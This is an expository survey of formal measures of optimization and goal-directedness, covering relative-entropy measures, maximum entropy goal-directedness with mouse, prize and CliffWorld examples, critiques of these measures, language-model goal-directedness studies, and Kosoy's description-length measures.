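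Another weakness, harder to fix, is that prizes nobody can get may affect the score. Adding a ninth prize worth 100 that nobody can ever get changes nothing about the choosers, but it lowers the better-of-two chooser's score from 0.25 bits to 0.02. This happens because p′ may include the new prize, and a small chance of getting it raises the average worth while adding almost no relative entropy. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel judged Garrabrant's measure "not obviously weird", but they had found the same flaw in their own utility-weighted measure, with an impossible catastrophe instead of an impossible prize.

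The measure is also far from additive across independent tasks. Suppose someone opens ten identical boxes, keeps the better of two draws from each, and cares about the total worth. A distribution that leaves all ten boxes to chance with probability 5/8, and otherwise gives the best prize in every box, has the same average total as this strategy. Every outcome keeps at least 5/8 of its default probability, so the score is at most log₂(8/5), or 0.68 bits, whether there are ten boxes or a thousand.

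All three problems (infinite scores for near-certainties, jackpots and many boxes) come from putting the default first. *Optimisation Measures* notes that other notions of disturbance are possible, and the obvious candidate is Wentworth's order, D(p′‖p). The better-of-two chooser then scores 0.245 bits, almost the same as before, but always taking the best prize scores 3 bits. Impossible jackpots have no effect, because p′ can't include anything the default excludes without making the score infinite. Ten identical boxes score exactly ten times as much as one. The drawback is that an improvement scores infinity whenever the default rules out everything that good. If the default is to get no prize, getting the prize worth 1 scores infinity in this order but only 0.22 bits in Garrabrant's.

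The table below gives MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's verdicts on the four proposals, with the exceptions just described. The last column is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes.

| Requirement | Yudkowsky | Utility-weighted | Altair's formula | Garrabrant | Rescaled expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | no | no | except where the default's expected utility is zero | except at extremes, such as the tidying robot | yes |
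| Invariance to scaling | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invariance to translation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict monotonicity | no | no | yes | for gains only | yes |
| Convex-linearity | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

### Doubts about the requirements

The first commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned the fourth and fifth requirements with an example. A person who wants to maximize income can take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The commenter asked why the robbery should count as less optimization when it is much harder to pull off. The reply was that one may want to credit only useful optimization, and a person who neither enjoys robbing people nor makes much money from it hasn't achieved much by their own standards. Garrabrant's measure likewise excludes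 the robber's extra effort as wasted, while plain relative entropy from the default would count it.

The commenter is discussing how hard a result is to bring about, whereas the reply is about how good the result is. Requiring the score to rise with expected utility assumes the second quantity from the start. If the score must also be convex-linear, expected utility is nearly the only measure that qualifies. Proposition 1 is therefore weak evidence against a theory of optimization in general, but strong evidence that such a theory can't be about expected utility, average over outcomes and still add something new about a single problem.

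MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suspected that utilities were the wrong starting point. Shannon had to derive a measure of information because probabilities don't measure it directly, but utilities arguably do measure optimization directly, so there may be nothing to derive. They also worried that the analogy with Shannon put form over substance, and that a search for the right quantity needs a clear use to guide it. Shannon himself considered his axioms secondary, which supports this worry.

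They also suspected that optimization has nothing to do with utility functions. Altair holds this view, and writes in *Draft*, an unfinished introduction to the subject, that the ordering of states is "emphatically not a utility function". On this view, the requirements that Yudkowsky's measure fails in the table don't count against it, because they concern utilities.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* replies that most real environments are uncertain, so comparing two agents requires numerical values as well as an ordering. Altair's bits can serve as those values, as they did for the two gambles. But the better optimizer is then the agent with the higher expected number of bits, so the measure again relies on something very like a utility function.

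## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt introduced maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. It starts from the system's choices, whereas the measures described so far start from outcomes, so an observer can apply them without knowing what choices the system faced.

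The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

### A mouse and some cheese

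MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves left or right.

The first step is to describe the situation as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The variables here are the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The position affects the move, and both affect the result. Because the arrows represent causes, the network can also be used to predict what would happen if someone intervened, for example by pushing the mouse to the left.

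The second step turns the network into a causal influence diagram, which distinguishes decisions and utilities from other variables. The analyst marks the move as a decision and adds a utility of +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. This utility is a hypothesis about the mouse, and nothing in the mouse's brain has to correspond to it. The mouse's policy is the probability of each move given the cheese's position.

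### The most random policy that does as well

A perfect mouse always goes to the cheese, but a mouse that goes there 80% of the time also seems to want it. The hypothesis that a mouse wants cheese must therefore allow for different levels of competence. For each attainable expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest-entropy policy that achieves it. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most uncertain distribution that fits what one knows.

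A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the right, but only 60% of the time when it is on the left, has the same expected utility. Its policy has an entropy of 0.34 nats, compared with 0.50 nats for a policy that succeeds 80% of the time on each side. The policy with equal success rates is the most random one with this expected utility, so it serves as the model.

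*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) justifies this choice by proving that the most random policy minimizes an observer's worst-case loss, measured as the average surprisal of the actions. Suppose an observer knows only that a mouse succeeds 80% of the time overall. Predicting 80% on each side gives an average loss of 0.50 nats per move, whichever side the mouse is better on. Predicting a higher success rate on the right gives a larger loss if the mouse is actually better on the left.

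When a system makes several decisions in a row, the kind of entropy matters. Ziebart and colleagues use causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each decision given only what has happened by then:

H(A‖S) = Σ H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1}).

S_t and A_t are the state and action at time t. Ordinary conditional entropy would also condition on later states. Because a mouse's square after a move reveals which way it went, the entropy would then be zero even for a mouse that moved at random.

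The entropy of the whole history has a different problem, because it includes the randomness of the world. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that maximizing it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Suppose someone who doesn't care which prize they get can take a known prize or a random draw from eight others. The entropy of the whole history is highest when all nine prizes are equally likely, so the model would choose the draw eight times out of nine. Maximizing causal entropy instead gives each option a probability of one half.

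Ziebart and colleagues developed the maximum causal entropy method for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour. In one test, they generated five noisy simulated flights of a helicopter trying to hover. An older method performed poorly because it looked for a cost function that made these flights optimal, and none did. The maximum causal entropy method allows for mistakes in the demonstrations, and the best controller for the costs it inferred always performed at least as well as they did, and often better.

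### From prediction to a score

MEG uses the same models but measures how well they predict. For a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (log π′(D | observations) − log(1/n_D))].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options in each. The maximum runs over the models π′, with at least one for each attainable expected utility. The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a uniform guess would predict it.

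For a single decision, each model is a soft-optimal policy. The probability of an action with expected utility u is proportional to e^(βu), where β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best actions, and when β is negative, it favours the worst ones.

The two utilities in the mouse example differ by 2, so the model's odds of going to the cheese are e^(2β) to 1. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which requires β = log 2, or about 0.69. The model's average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50 nats. A uniform guess has an average log-probability of −0.69 nats, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats. A perfect mouse scores 0.69 nats, which is 1 bit. The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19 nats, although an observer who knew its habits could beat a uniform guess by 0.36 nats, because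 the goal of reaching the cheese explains only part of what is predictable about its behavior.

It would be simpler to insert a utility function into Ziebart's original formula, as researchers often do with neural networks, but this in effect fixes β at 1. Ziebart's method can do this because it learns the reward function's weights, including their scale, from the behaviour, whereas a utility function supplied in advance has an arbitrary scale. With utilities of +1 and −1, the formula gives the mouse an 88% chance of going to the cheese. Doubling the utilities raises this to 98%. For a perfect mouse, the average log-probability then improves from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse seems more goal-directed only because the utilities are larger.

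Doubling the utilities has an even stranger effect for the 80% mouse. The hypothesis that it wants cheese goes from predicting its behaviour 0.17 nats better than a uniform guess to predicting it about 0.125 nats worse. MEG avoids this by fitting β to the behaviour, so doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

In the eight-prize example, let each action be taking a particular prize, and let the utility be that prize's worth. The soft-optimal policy that matches the better-of-two chooser's average worth of 4.81 has β of about 0.269, so it takes each prize about 1.31 times as often as the one below it. It takes the best prize 27% of the time, against 23% for the actual chooser. The MEG score is 0.245 bits, the same as Garrabrant's measure with the arguments in Wentworth's order, because MEG is also a minimum relative entropy. The chooser's full relative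 entropy from the default is 0.27 bits, so a preference for worth accounts for all but 0.025 bits of the predictability of its choices.

But the better-of-two chooser can't take any prize at will. A more faithful model has two actions, keeping the first draw or keeping the second, and includes both draws as observations. The best predictor keeps the better prize and tosses a coin if the two are equal. The score rises to 0.875 bits, which is also the joint relative entropy of the draws and the choice. The behaviour is the same as before, but it seems far more deliberate when the model includes only the two options the chooser had.

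### Four results

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. These changes give each level of expected utility a new value, but the most random policies at each level stay the same. Because the multiplier can be negative, a utility function and its negative get the same score.

The score is provably never negative and never exceeds Σ log n_D. A uniformly random policy scores zero. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. The limit grows with the number of decisions, because a longer task offers more chances to see evidence of a goal. When several policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence. If every outcome were worth the same, every policy would be optimal and would score zero.

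The original proof that the score can't be negative was wrong. A reader pointed out that log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a bad model can predict far worse than a uniform guess. MacDermott agreed and gave a new proof. The uniform policy is always one of the models, because it is the most random way to get its own expected utility. It scores zero as the predictor, so the maximum over the models can't be negative.

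Third, a system scores zero for a goal it can't affect, because all policies then have the same expected utility and the only model is the uniform policy.

The last result concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent that wants something next week usually has to control something tomorrow to get it, and an observer may be unable to tell the means from the end. Suppose the score allows any utility function over the variables in question, and all the information connecting the decisions with a distant target T passes through intermediate variables S. Then the decisions are at least as goal-directed toward S as toward T.

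The proof constructs a utility function for S. Give each state s the average utility of the distant results that follow from it:

U_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) U_T(t).

Every policy has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T. The models for T are therefore also models for S, and adding models can't lower the maximum. For example, the better-of-two chooser has at most 0.19 bits of goal-directedness with respect to a label that shows only whether a prize is among the best four, but up to 0.27 bits with respect to the prize itself.

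With a fixed utility function, the distance between a decision and its outcome may not affect MEG. The courier, for example, has an even chance of swapping the chosen prize for a random one, so the expected worth of the delivered prize is half the chosen prize's worth plus 1.75. This only rescales the worth, so someone who always takes the best prize scores 3 bits whether MEG is measured on the chosen prize or the delivered one. Wentworth's relative entropy falls from 3 bits to 0.78 over the same step. Ten couriers in a row would still leave the MEG score at 3 bits, but one who always swapped the prize would reduce it to zero. MEG thus measures how deliberate a choice looks, even if the choice has very little effect on the outcome.

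### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to this case by taking the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those over some chosen target variables. For the mouse, the target could be whether it gets the cheese. Up to scale, there are then only three possibilities: it wants the cheese, it wants to avoid it, or it doesn't care.

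Allowing every utility function makes a large difference for someone who always takes the prize worth 3. They do slightly worse than random by the prizes' ordinary values, but a utility function that values only this prize predicts their behaviour perfectly.

| Chooser | MEG for the prizes' worth (bits) | Highest MEG for any utility over prizes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 3 | 3 |
| Worse of two draws | 0.245 | 0.27 |
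| Always the prize worth 3 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Single random draw | 0 | 0 |
| Better of two draws | 0.245 | 0.27 |
| Always the best | 3 | 3 |

The last column is the relative entropy from the default. When the prizes are the actions and every utility function is allowed, an observer can set each prize's utility to the logarithm of its probability, as in Ortega and Braun's conversion, and the model then matches the chooser exactly. If the class of utility functions is large, the target variables therefore have to be something other than the actions, or every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

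### Computing the score

A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated choice. At each step, the system observes the current state and acts, and the next state depends only on that state and the action. MacDermott and colleagues show that for every attainable expected utility, there is exactly one most random policy that achieves it, and that this policy is soft-optimal.

To find this policy, a program works backwards from the last decision. The value of a final action is its expected utility. The value of an earlier action is the expected utility at that step plus a softened maximum of the values available at the next step:

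Q_t(d, s) = E[U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_{t+1}(d′, s′))].

The sum runs over the actions d′ in the next state s′. An ordinary planner would use the highest next value instead of this softened maximum. The policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ).

Suppose a mouse must make two correct moves to reach some cheese, and utility is 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. Only one of the four possible sequences of moves succeeds. With β = log 9, the successful sequence gets nine times the weight of each other sequence, so the model succeeds 9/12 = 75% of the time. It makes the first move correctly with probability 5/6 and, if that move is correct, the second with probability 9/10. Any mouse that succeeds 75% of the time scores 0.55 nats, out of a possible 1.39.

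The algorithm finds β by comparing averages. The rate at which the prediction improves as β rises is

E_π[U] − E_{π_β}[U],

the actual policy's expected utility minus the model's. If the system does better than the model, the algorithm raises β, and if it does worse, the algorithm lowers β. With the better-of-two chooser, it starts from a random model whose average is 3.5 and raises β until the average reaches 4.81. The quality of the prediction has a single peak as a function of β, so this procedure can't get stuck at a lower one. For a perfectly optimal policy, β keeps growing without end, but the score converges.

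When the goal is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts the utility function, which can be a neural network. It may then stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

An observer who has recordings of behaviour but no access to the policy can average over the recordings. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but fitting β to a small sample tends to make the score too high. With a single random draw from the eight prizes, for example, the fitted score is 3 bits if the prize is the best or the worst. Averaged over all eight prizes, it is about 1.09 bits, although the true score is zero. The bias disappears as the number of recordings grows. With n independent recordings and one known utility function, the bias is roughly 1/(2n) nats. A flexible neural network can overfit much more.

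The algorithm has to determine what would happen under other policies, so recordings of an agent's behavior aren't enough. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in large environments.

### The CliffWorld experiments

In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind also blows it up one square. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-goal version, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units represented the utility of each square.

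The first experiment replaced some of an optimal policy's moves with random ones. With random moves 10% of the time, the score was 2.4 nats for the real reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the algorithm found. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

In the second experiment, an optimal policy for the same one-square goal scored 37.8 nats for the real reward, so a small proportion of random moves removed most of the score. This is probably because soft-optimal policies make mistakes that lose a lot of reward much less often than mistakes that lose little. An agent that moves at random one time in ten is as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move, and a soft-optimal model can match its poor average reward only by acting very randomly everywhere. The score therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as their number.

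The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and used an optimal policy for each goal size.

| Squares in the goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the real reward (nats) | 37.8 | 21.4 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Score with the goal unknown (nats) | 34.3 | 32.1 | 33.6 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The scores for the real reward mostly fall as the goal grows, though the last one rises slightly. The scores with the goal unknown stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the real reward does.

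In the first column, the unknown-goal score is lower than the score for the real reward. The neural network could have represented a reward for one square, so the true maximum should be at least about 37.8. The algorithm evidently did not find the best utility function, even in a world of 40 squares.

### Variables, mistakes and opposites

Every MEG score depends on how the analyst divides up the world. If the analyst counts each of the best prize's eight colours as a separate action, always taking that prize scores 0.91 bits instead of 3. Yudkowsky's measure showed the same drop when it counted outcomes. Weighting outcomes by their default probabilities solved the problem for that measure, but MEG's baseline is always a uniform choice among the listed actions.

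The score also depends on the choice of target variables. A mouse that always goes left scores zero for getting the cheese, which it finds half the time, but has the highest possible score for ending up on the left. A language model that always gives the same answer would have the highest possible score for producing that text, but an observer would learn very little from this. If the analyst leaves out the variable a system is directed at, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. One alternative is to penalize complicated utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues do in a Bayesian test based on description length.

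Another criticism is that MEG measures a system's behaviour in its usual surroundings without testing what happens when those surroundings change. The reader who found the faulty proof gave the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to seal a bottle. If an analyst treats the rock's size as a decision with eight equally likely values, the rock scores 3 bits for sealing the bottle. If the opening instead varies at random among the eight sizes, the rock fits one time in eight, no more often than a random rock, and the score drops to zero. The calculation can therefore show that the rock isn't goal-directed, but only if the analyst includes other openings.

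An earlier method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues does look for systems that adapt to such changes. It requires an analyst to label some variables as mechanisms, which determine how other variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues show that the method finds an agent in the mouse example when the diagram has these labels, but finds none in an equivalent diagram without them. MEG gives both diagrams the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG under interventions to combine the advantages of the two methods, but left this for later work.

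Changed surroundings matter most when the purpose is to predict how an AI will behave in new situations. In a comment on *grokking the intentional stance*, Rohin Shah argued that arguments about AI risk often use goal-directedness to explain why an AI would do something new and dangerous. If goal-directedness only means that an observer can predict the AI by ascribing goals to it, the explanation is incomplete because it doesn't explain why the prediction works. A high MEG score has the same limitation. If all the cheese in a grid is yellow, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks yellow things have identical scores, even if they would respond differently to a yellow sponge.

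Another objection is that MEG scores thwarting a goal as highly as pursuing it. The worse-of-two chooser gets 0.245 bits, and someone who always takes the worst prize gets 3. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and consistently avoiding the cheese is no accident either. For those who prefer a signed measure, they suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than random, so the two choosers would score −0.245 and −3 bits. This resolves the objection for a known goal, but when the goal is unknown the sign carries little information, because reversing the utility function also reverses the sign.

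### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a measure cannot be objective. Some of their arguments concern cases where a mouse's path through a grid makes no difference to the outcome. If the grid has no cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. Another case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They conclude that the definition is too permissive because it counts any agent as goal-directed toward things it cannot influence.

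MEG handles both cases better than this suggests. If all policies have the same expected utility, the uniform policy is the only model and every mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the missing cheese but object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The scores are equal only because none of the behaviours provides any evidence of goal-directedness. Falling into the black hole also scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem about causal influence applies here, since the mouse's moves may still lead to different states, but the proof needs only equal expected utilities.

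In their harder example, two mice can both smell the cheese, and each one's move depends on what it expects the other to do. A causal model of this situation contains a loop, which an ordinary causal Bayesian network doesn't allow, and solving the game takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Ziebart and colleagues had already found a partial solution for games in which players take turns. If the other players' policies are known, they can be treated as part of the environment, which leaves a problem with only one agent. This makes it possible to score one mouse when the other's policy is fixed, but it doesn't show how either mouse would respond if the other changed its strategy.

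Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat it now or keep it for later, or only to stop being hungry. MEG can't distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it when both predict the same moves. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem because, as Gleave and Toyer note, many reward functions fit any given behaviour. An experimenter can rule some of them out by offering the mouse new choices, but some distinctions will always remain untested.

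Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these problems that a score shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system. They argue that anyone who follows Dennett must accept this, because on his account several interpretations of the same system can be equally valid. Dennett himself was less sceptical. He held that beliefs are objective, although an observer can discern them only by adopting the intentional stance and confirm them only by the stance's success.

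*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional and assumes that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a measure like MEG answers the worry by making the interpretation explicit. This seems right, because two observers who agree on the variables, the utility function and the system's policy must calculate the same score. Whether a preference for cheese predicts a mouse's moves better than chance is a fact about the mouse in that grid. But the score can't identify a single correct choice of variables. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to keep such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions fit.

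### Separating goals from ability

Poor performance may come from a lack of ability or a lack of interest. Everitt, who had helped develop MEG, later worked on a measure that tries to separate the two in language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, 0 means it does no better than random, and a negative score means it does worse than random. In one task, the model has to build towers of a certain height, so the researchers also need to know how accurately it can measure blocks.

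The better-of-two chooser's score depends on what counts as its ability. If it can see only two prizes and keeps the better one, it scores 1, but if it can see all eight and gets the same average worth, it scores 0.375, its share of the largest possible gain. Like MEG, this measure changes with the model of the options, but it doesn't use entropy, and a longer task doesn't raise its maximum.

Mistaken beliefs can also cause poor performance. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They cite MEG but use other measures to compare the model's moves with an optimal policy. One of these, the share of moves that were optimal, fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant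 difference, which suggests that the model responded to the task rather than to superficial features of the layout.

In grids with a key but no door, where the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A measure based only on the stated goal would count these detours as noise, whereas MEG with an unknown utility function could in principle detect an attraction to keys.

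Arghal and colleagues then trained small neural networks to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry but usually placed the agent and the goal close to their real positions. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. Many apparent lapses in goal-directedness may therefore have been errors about where things were. They would still lower the model's MEG as MacDermott and colleagues define it, because that definition uses the value of each move in the real environment.

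Examining a system's internals also has problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given only the networks' weights could not tell which task a network had learned. Arghal and colleagues had more success with a model's activity, but they found it hard to show that the model uses the picture they reconstructed from it. When they replaced the activity in a single layer with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once.

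## Measures built on description length

Someone who always takes the prize worth 3 gets the highest possible MEG score if an analyst allows every utility function, because one of them values only that prize. Similarly, any policy that makes no random choices is optimal for a utility function that rewards doing exactly what the policy does. Beliefs can be contrived too. Whatever an agent wants, its policy is optimal if it is convinced that every other action leads to disaster. Everything is therefore goal-directed if "goal-directed" means "optimal for some utility function and some beliefs".

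MEG avoids this problem by having the analyst choose target variables other than the actions. Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence allows any utility function but penalizes longer descriptions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) also treats complicated goals as less credible than simple ones.

A penalty on description length may not work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational an agent is and has to split its policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. One split has a reward function that assigns zero reward to everything and a planner that carries out the policy regardless. Another has a reward function that rewards following the policy and a planner that greedily maximizes reward. Both are almost as short as the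 shortest program for the policy itself, so a preference for short descriptions gives no reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity can't distinguish the true split from others that would lead to very bad decisions on the agent's behalf. The observer needs further assumptions, which can't be learned by watching the agent.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy looks for a large gap between two descriptions instead of a single short one. A policy is goal-directed if its goal is easy to state but every policy that achieves the goal as well is complicated. Formally, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as high an expected utility satisfies

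K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, and ζ describes how the agent expects its surroundings to respond to its actions. The Solomonoff prior, ζ₀, considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program. The relative entropy D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the charge for holding unusual beliefs. (With U and ζ fixed, Kosoy notes, the score is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies.)

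Suppose the shortest program for some game-playing policy is 1,000 bits long. The table gives invented figures for three goals we might attribute to the policy.

| Goal | Utility function and prior (bits) | Shortest policy that does as well (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do exactly what this policy does | 1,020 | 1,000 | −20 |
| Make only legal moves | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| Win as often as possible | 150 | 900 | 750 |

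The contrived goal has to contain the whole policy, so it doesn't shorten the description. Legal play and winning are both easy to describe, but only winning is hard to achieve. The score is the highest difference over all goals, so winning gives this policy its score of 750.

A reader objected that a short wrapper turns any policy into a reward function, so every policy has a goal at most a few bits longer than itself. Kosoy agreed, but replied that a policy scores high only if it has a goal far shorter than itself. The goal made with the wrapper is never that short, though the policy may have another goal that is.

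A short description of the behaviour isn't enough for a high score either. A machine that always presses the same button has a very short program, and its score can't exceed the length of that program by more than a constant. Similarly, in the example of the eight prizes, "take the best one" is hardly longer than "more worth is better", so even the chooser who always takes the best prize scores close to zero. The overhead of the programming language is much larger than any difference between the choosers.

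### A loophole in the prior

Kosoy was right that nobody could cheat by hiding the policy in the utility function, but wrong that the same holds for the prior. The relative entropy penalizes a prior for neglecting possibilities, but hardly at all for adding strange ones.

Suppose a policy blindly plays a list of 1,000 coin tosses. The goal is to avoid disaster for 1,000 moves, and the prior gives a quarter of its weight to ζ₀ and three quarters to a world where any departure from the list causes a disaster. The penalty for this prior is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The coin-toss policy succeeds with probability at least 3/4, and any policy that would depart from the list succeeds with probability at most 1/4. Every policy that does as well must therefore contain the list, which takes about 1,000 bits. If the utility function takes 50 bits, the coin-toss policy scores about 1,000 − 50 − 2 = 948.

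The later version by Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, removes this loophole. Its name is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

g(π) = sup [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

The minimum is over policies that do at least as well as π, as before. M is a universal machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language, and the agent's prior is the Solomonoff prior for that language. The supremum is over all U and M. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes both, so it is larger for a language built to favour the list of coin tosses, because the program has to encode the list.

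For a computable policy, ADAM is at most K(π), up to a constant. Kosoy therefore interprets ADAM as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. In the invented game, that would be 750 of the 1,000 bits.

### Pricing time and memory

Kosoy at first thought that Kolmogorov complexity could not support such a measure. The optimal policy can be described as "the optimal policy for this goal and this prior", which is only a few words longer than the goal and the prior, so there seemed to be no real gap between the two description lengths. But this phrase isn't a program, and in general no program can compute the optimal policy, because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable even though each of its hypotheses is computable. Programs can only approximate the optimal policy, and better approximations may need more and more bits.

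The gap does vanish where a program can find the best policy. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, although it would never finish in practice, so perfect chess scores little more than zero on this measure. A reader commenting on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* similarly argued that some very capable general-purpose optimizers may have low scores, because an explicit search algorithm is short and the astronomically large number of steps it runs for can also be specified briefly. Kosoy agreed and expects the unbounded measure to be only a toy model.

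The bounded version charges for computing resources as well. It represents a policy as a machine with finitely many internal states, implemented by a circuit that a program constructs. The cost C of the policy combines five quantities:

- the length of the program;
- the size of the circuit, which stands for computing time;
- the memory the circuit needs;
- the time the program takes to construct the circuit;
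- the memory the program needs to do so.

For a neural network, the circuit's terms correspond to running the trained network and the program's terms to training it. Each quantity has a weight in the total, and program length has weight one. The two times enter as logarithms so that a brute-force search over n unknown bits, which takes about 2ⁿ steps, adds roughly as much to the total as writing the n bits into the program. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess. If each doubling of time adds one bit, searching them all adds about 400 bits to the perfect player's total. If no method with a lower total plays as well, perfect chess can now get a score in the hundreds.

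The penalties on computation are a matter of choice, but Kosoy argues that raising them can lower a score by no more than a constant, so an agent that scores high under small penalties still does under larger ones. Lowering the penalties, however, can turn a high score into a low one, as the chess player shows.

### The choice of machine

An older measure, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, averages a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The policy with the highest score is AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which maximizes expected reward under the Solomonoff prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* identifies two limitations. The Legg–Hutter measure takes the reward as given, as part of what the agent observes, so it can't be used to infer what a system wants. The score also depends on the choice of universal machine, and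 no useful theorem limits how much that choice can change it.

This dependence can be extreme. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe machines that make AIXI misbehave drastically, and conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Kosoy describes a machine whose prior makes AIXI repeat one action forever, because AIXI expects anything else to lead to an inescapable hell. This AIXI still gets the highest possible score, because the score is calculated with the same prior.

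Kosoy's measure changes by at most a constant when the machine changes, as Kolmogorov complexity does. ADAM achieves this by considering every machine's prior and penalizing each one for the description of its machine. AIXI's score is infinite and stays infinite when a constant is added, so whether a policy is perfectly goal-directed doesn't depend on the machine. The guarantee is weaker for finite scores, because the constant may be larger than a low score.

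### Kosoy's conjectures

Little has been proved about either version. Kosoy conjectured that chance rarely produces goal-directed intelligence, meaning that a policy drawn at random by a simple procedure should have a low expected score, even though most random policies are very complex. The list of coin tosses is a counterexample for the first, unbounded definition, since longer lists get ever higher scores. For ADAM, the conjecture remains open, as does the question of how closely the possible scores are spaced. A policy that runs on a machine with n internal states has an ADAM score of at most about n log n, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether any such policies come close to that limit.

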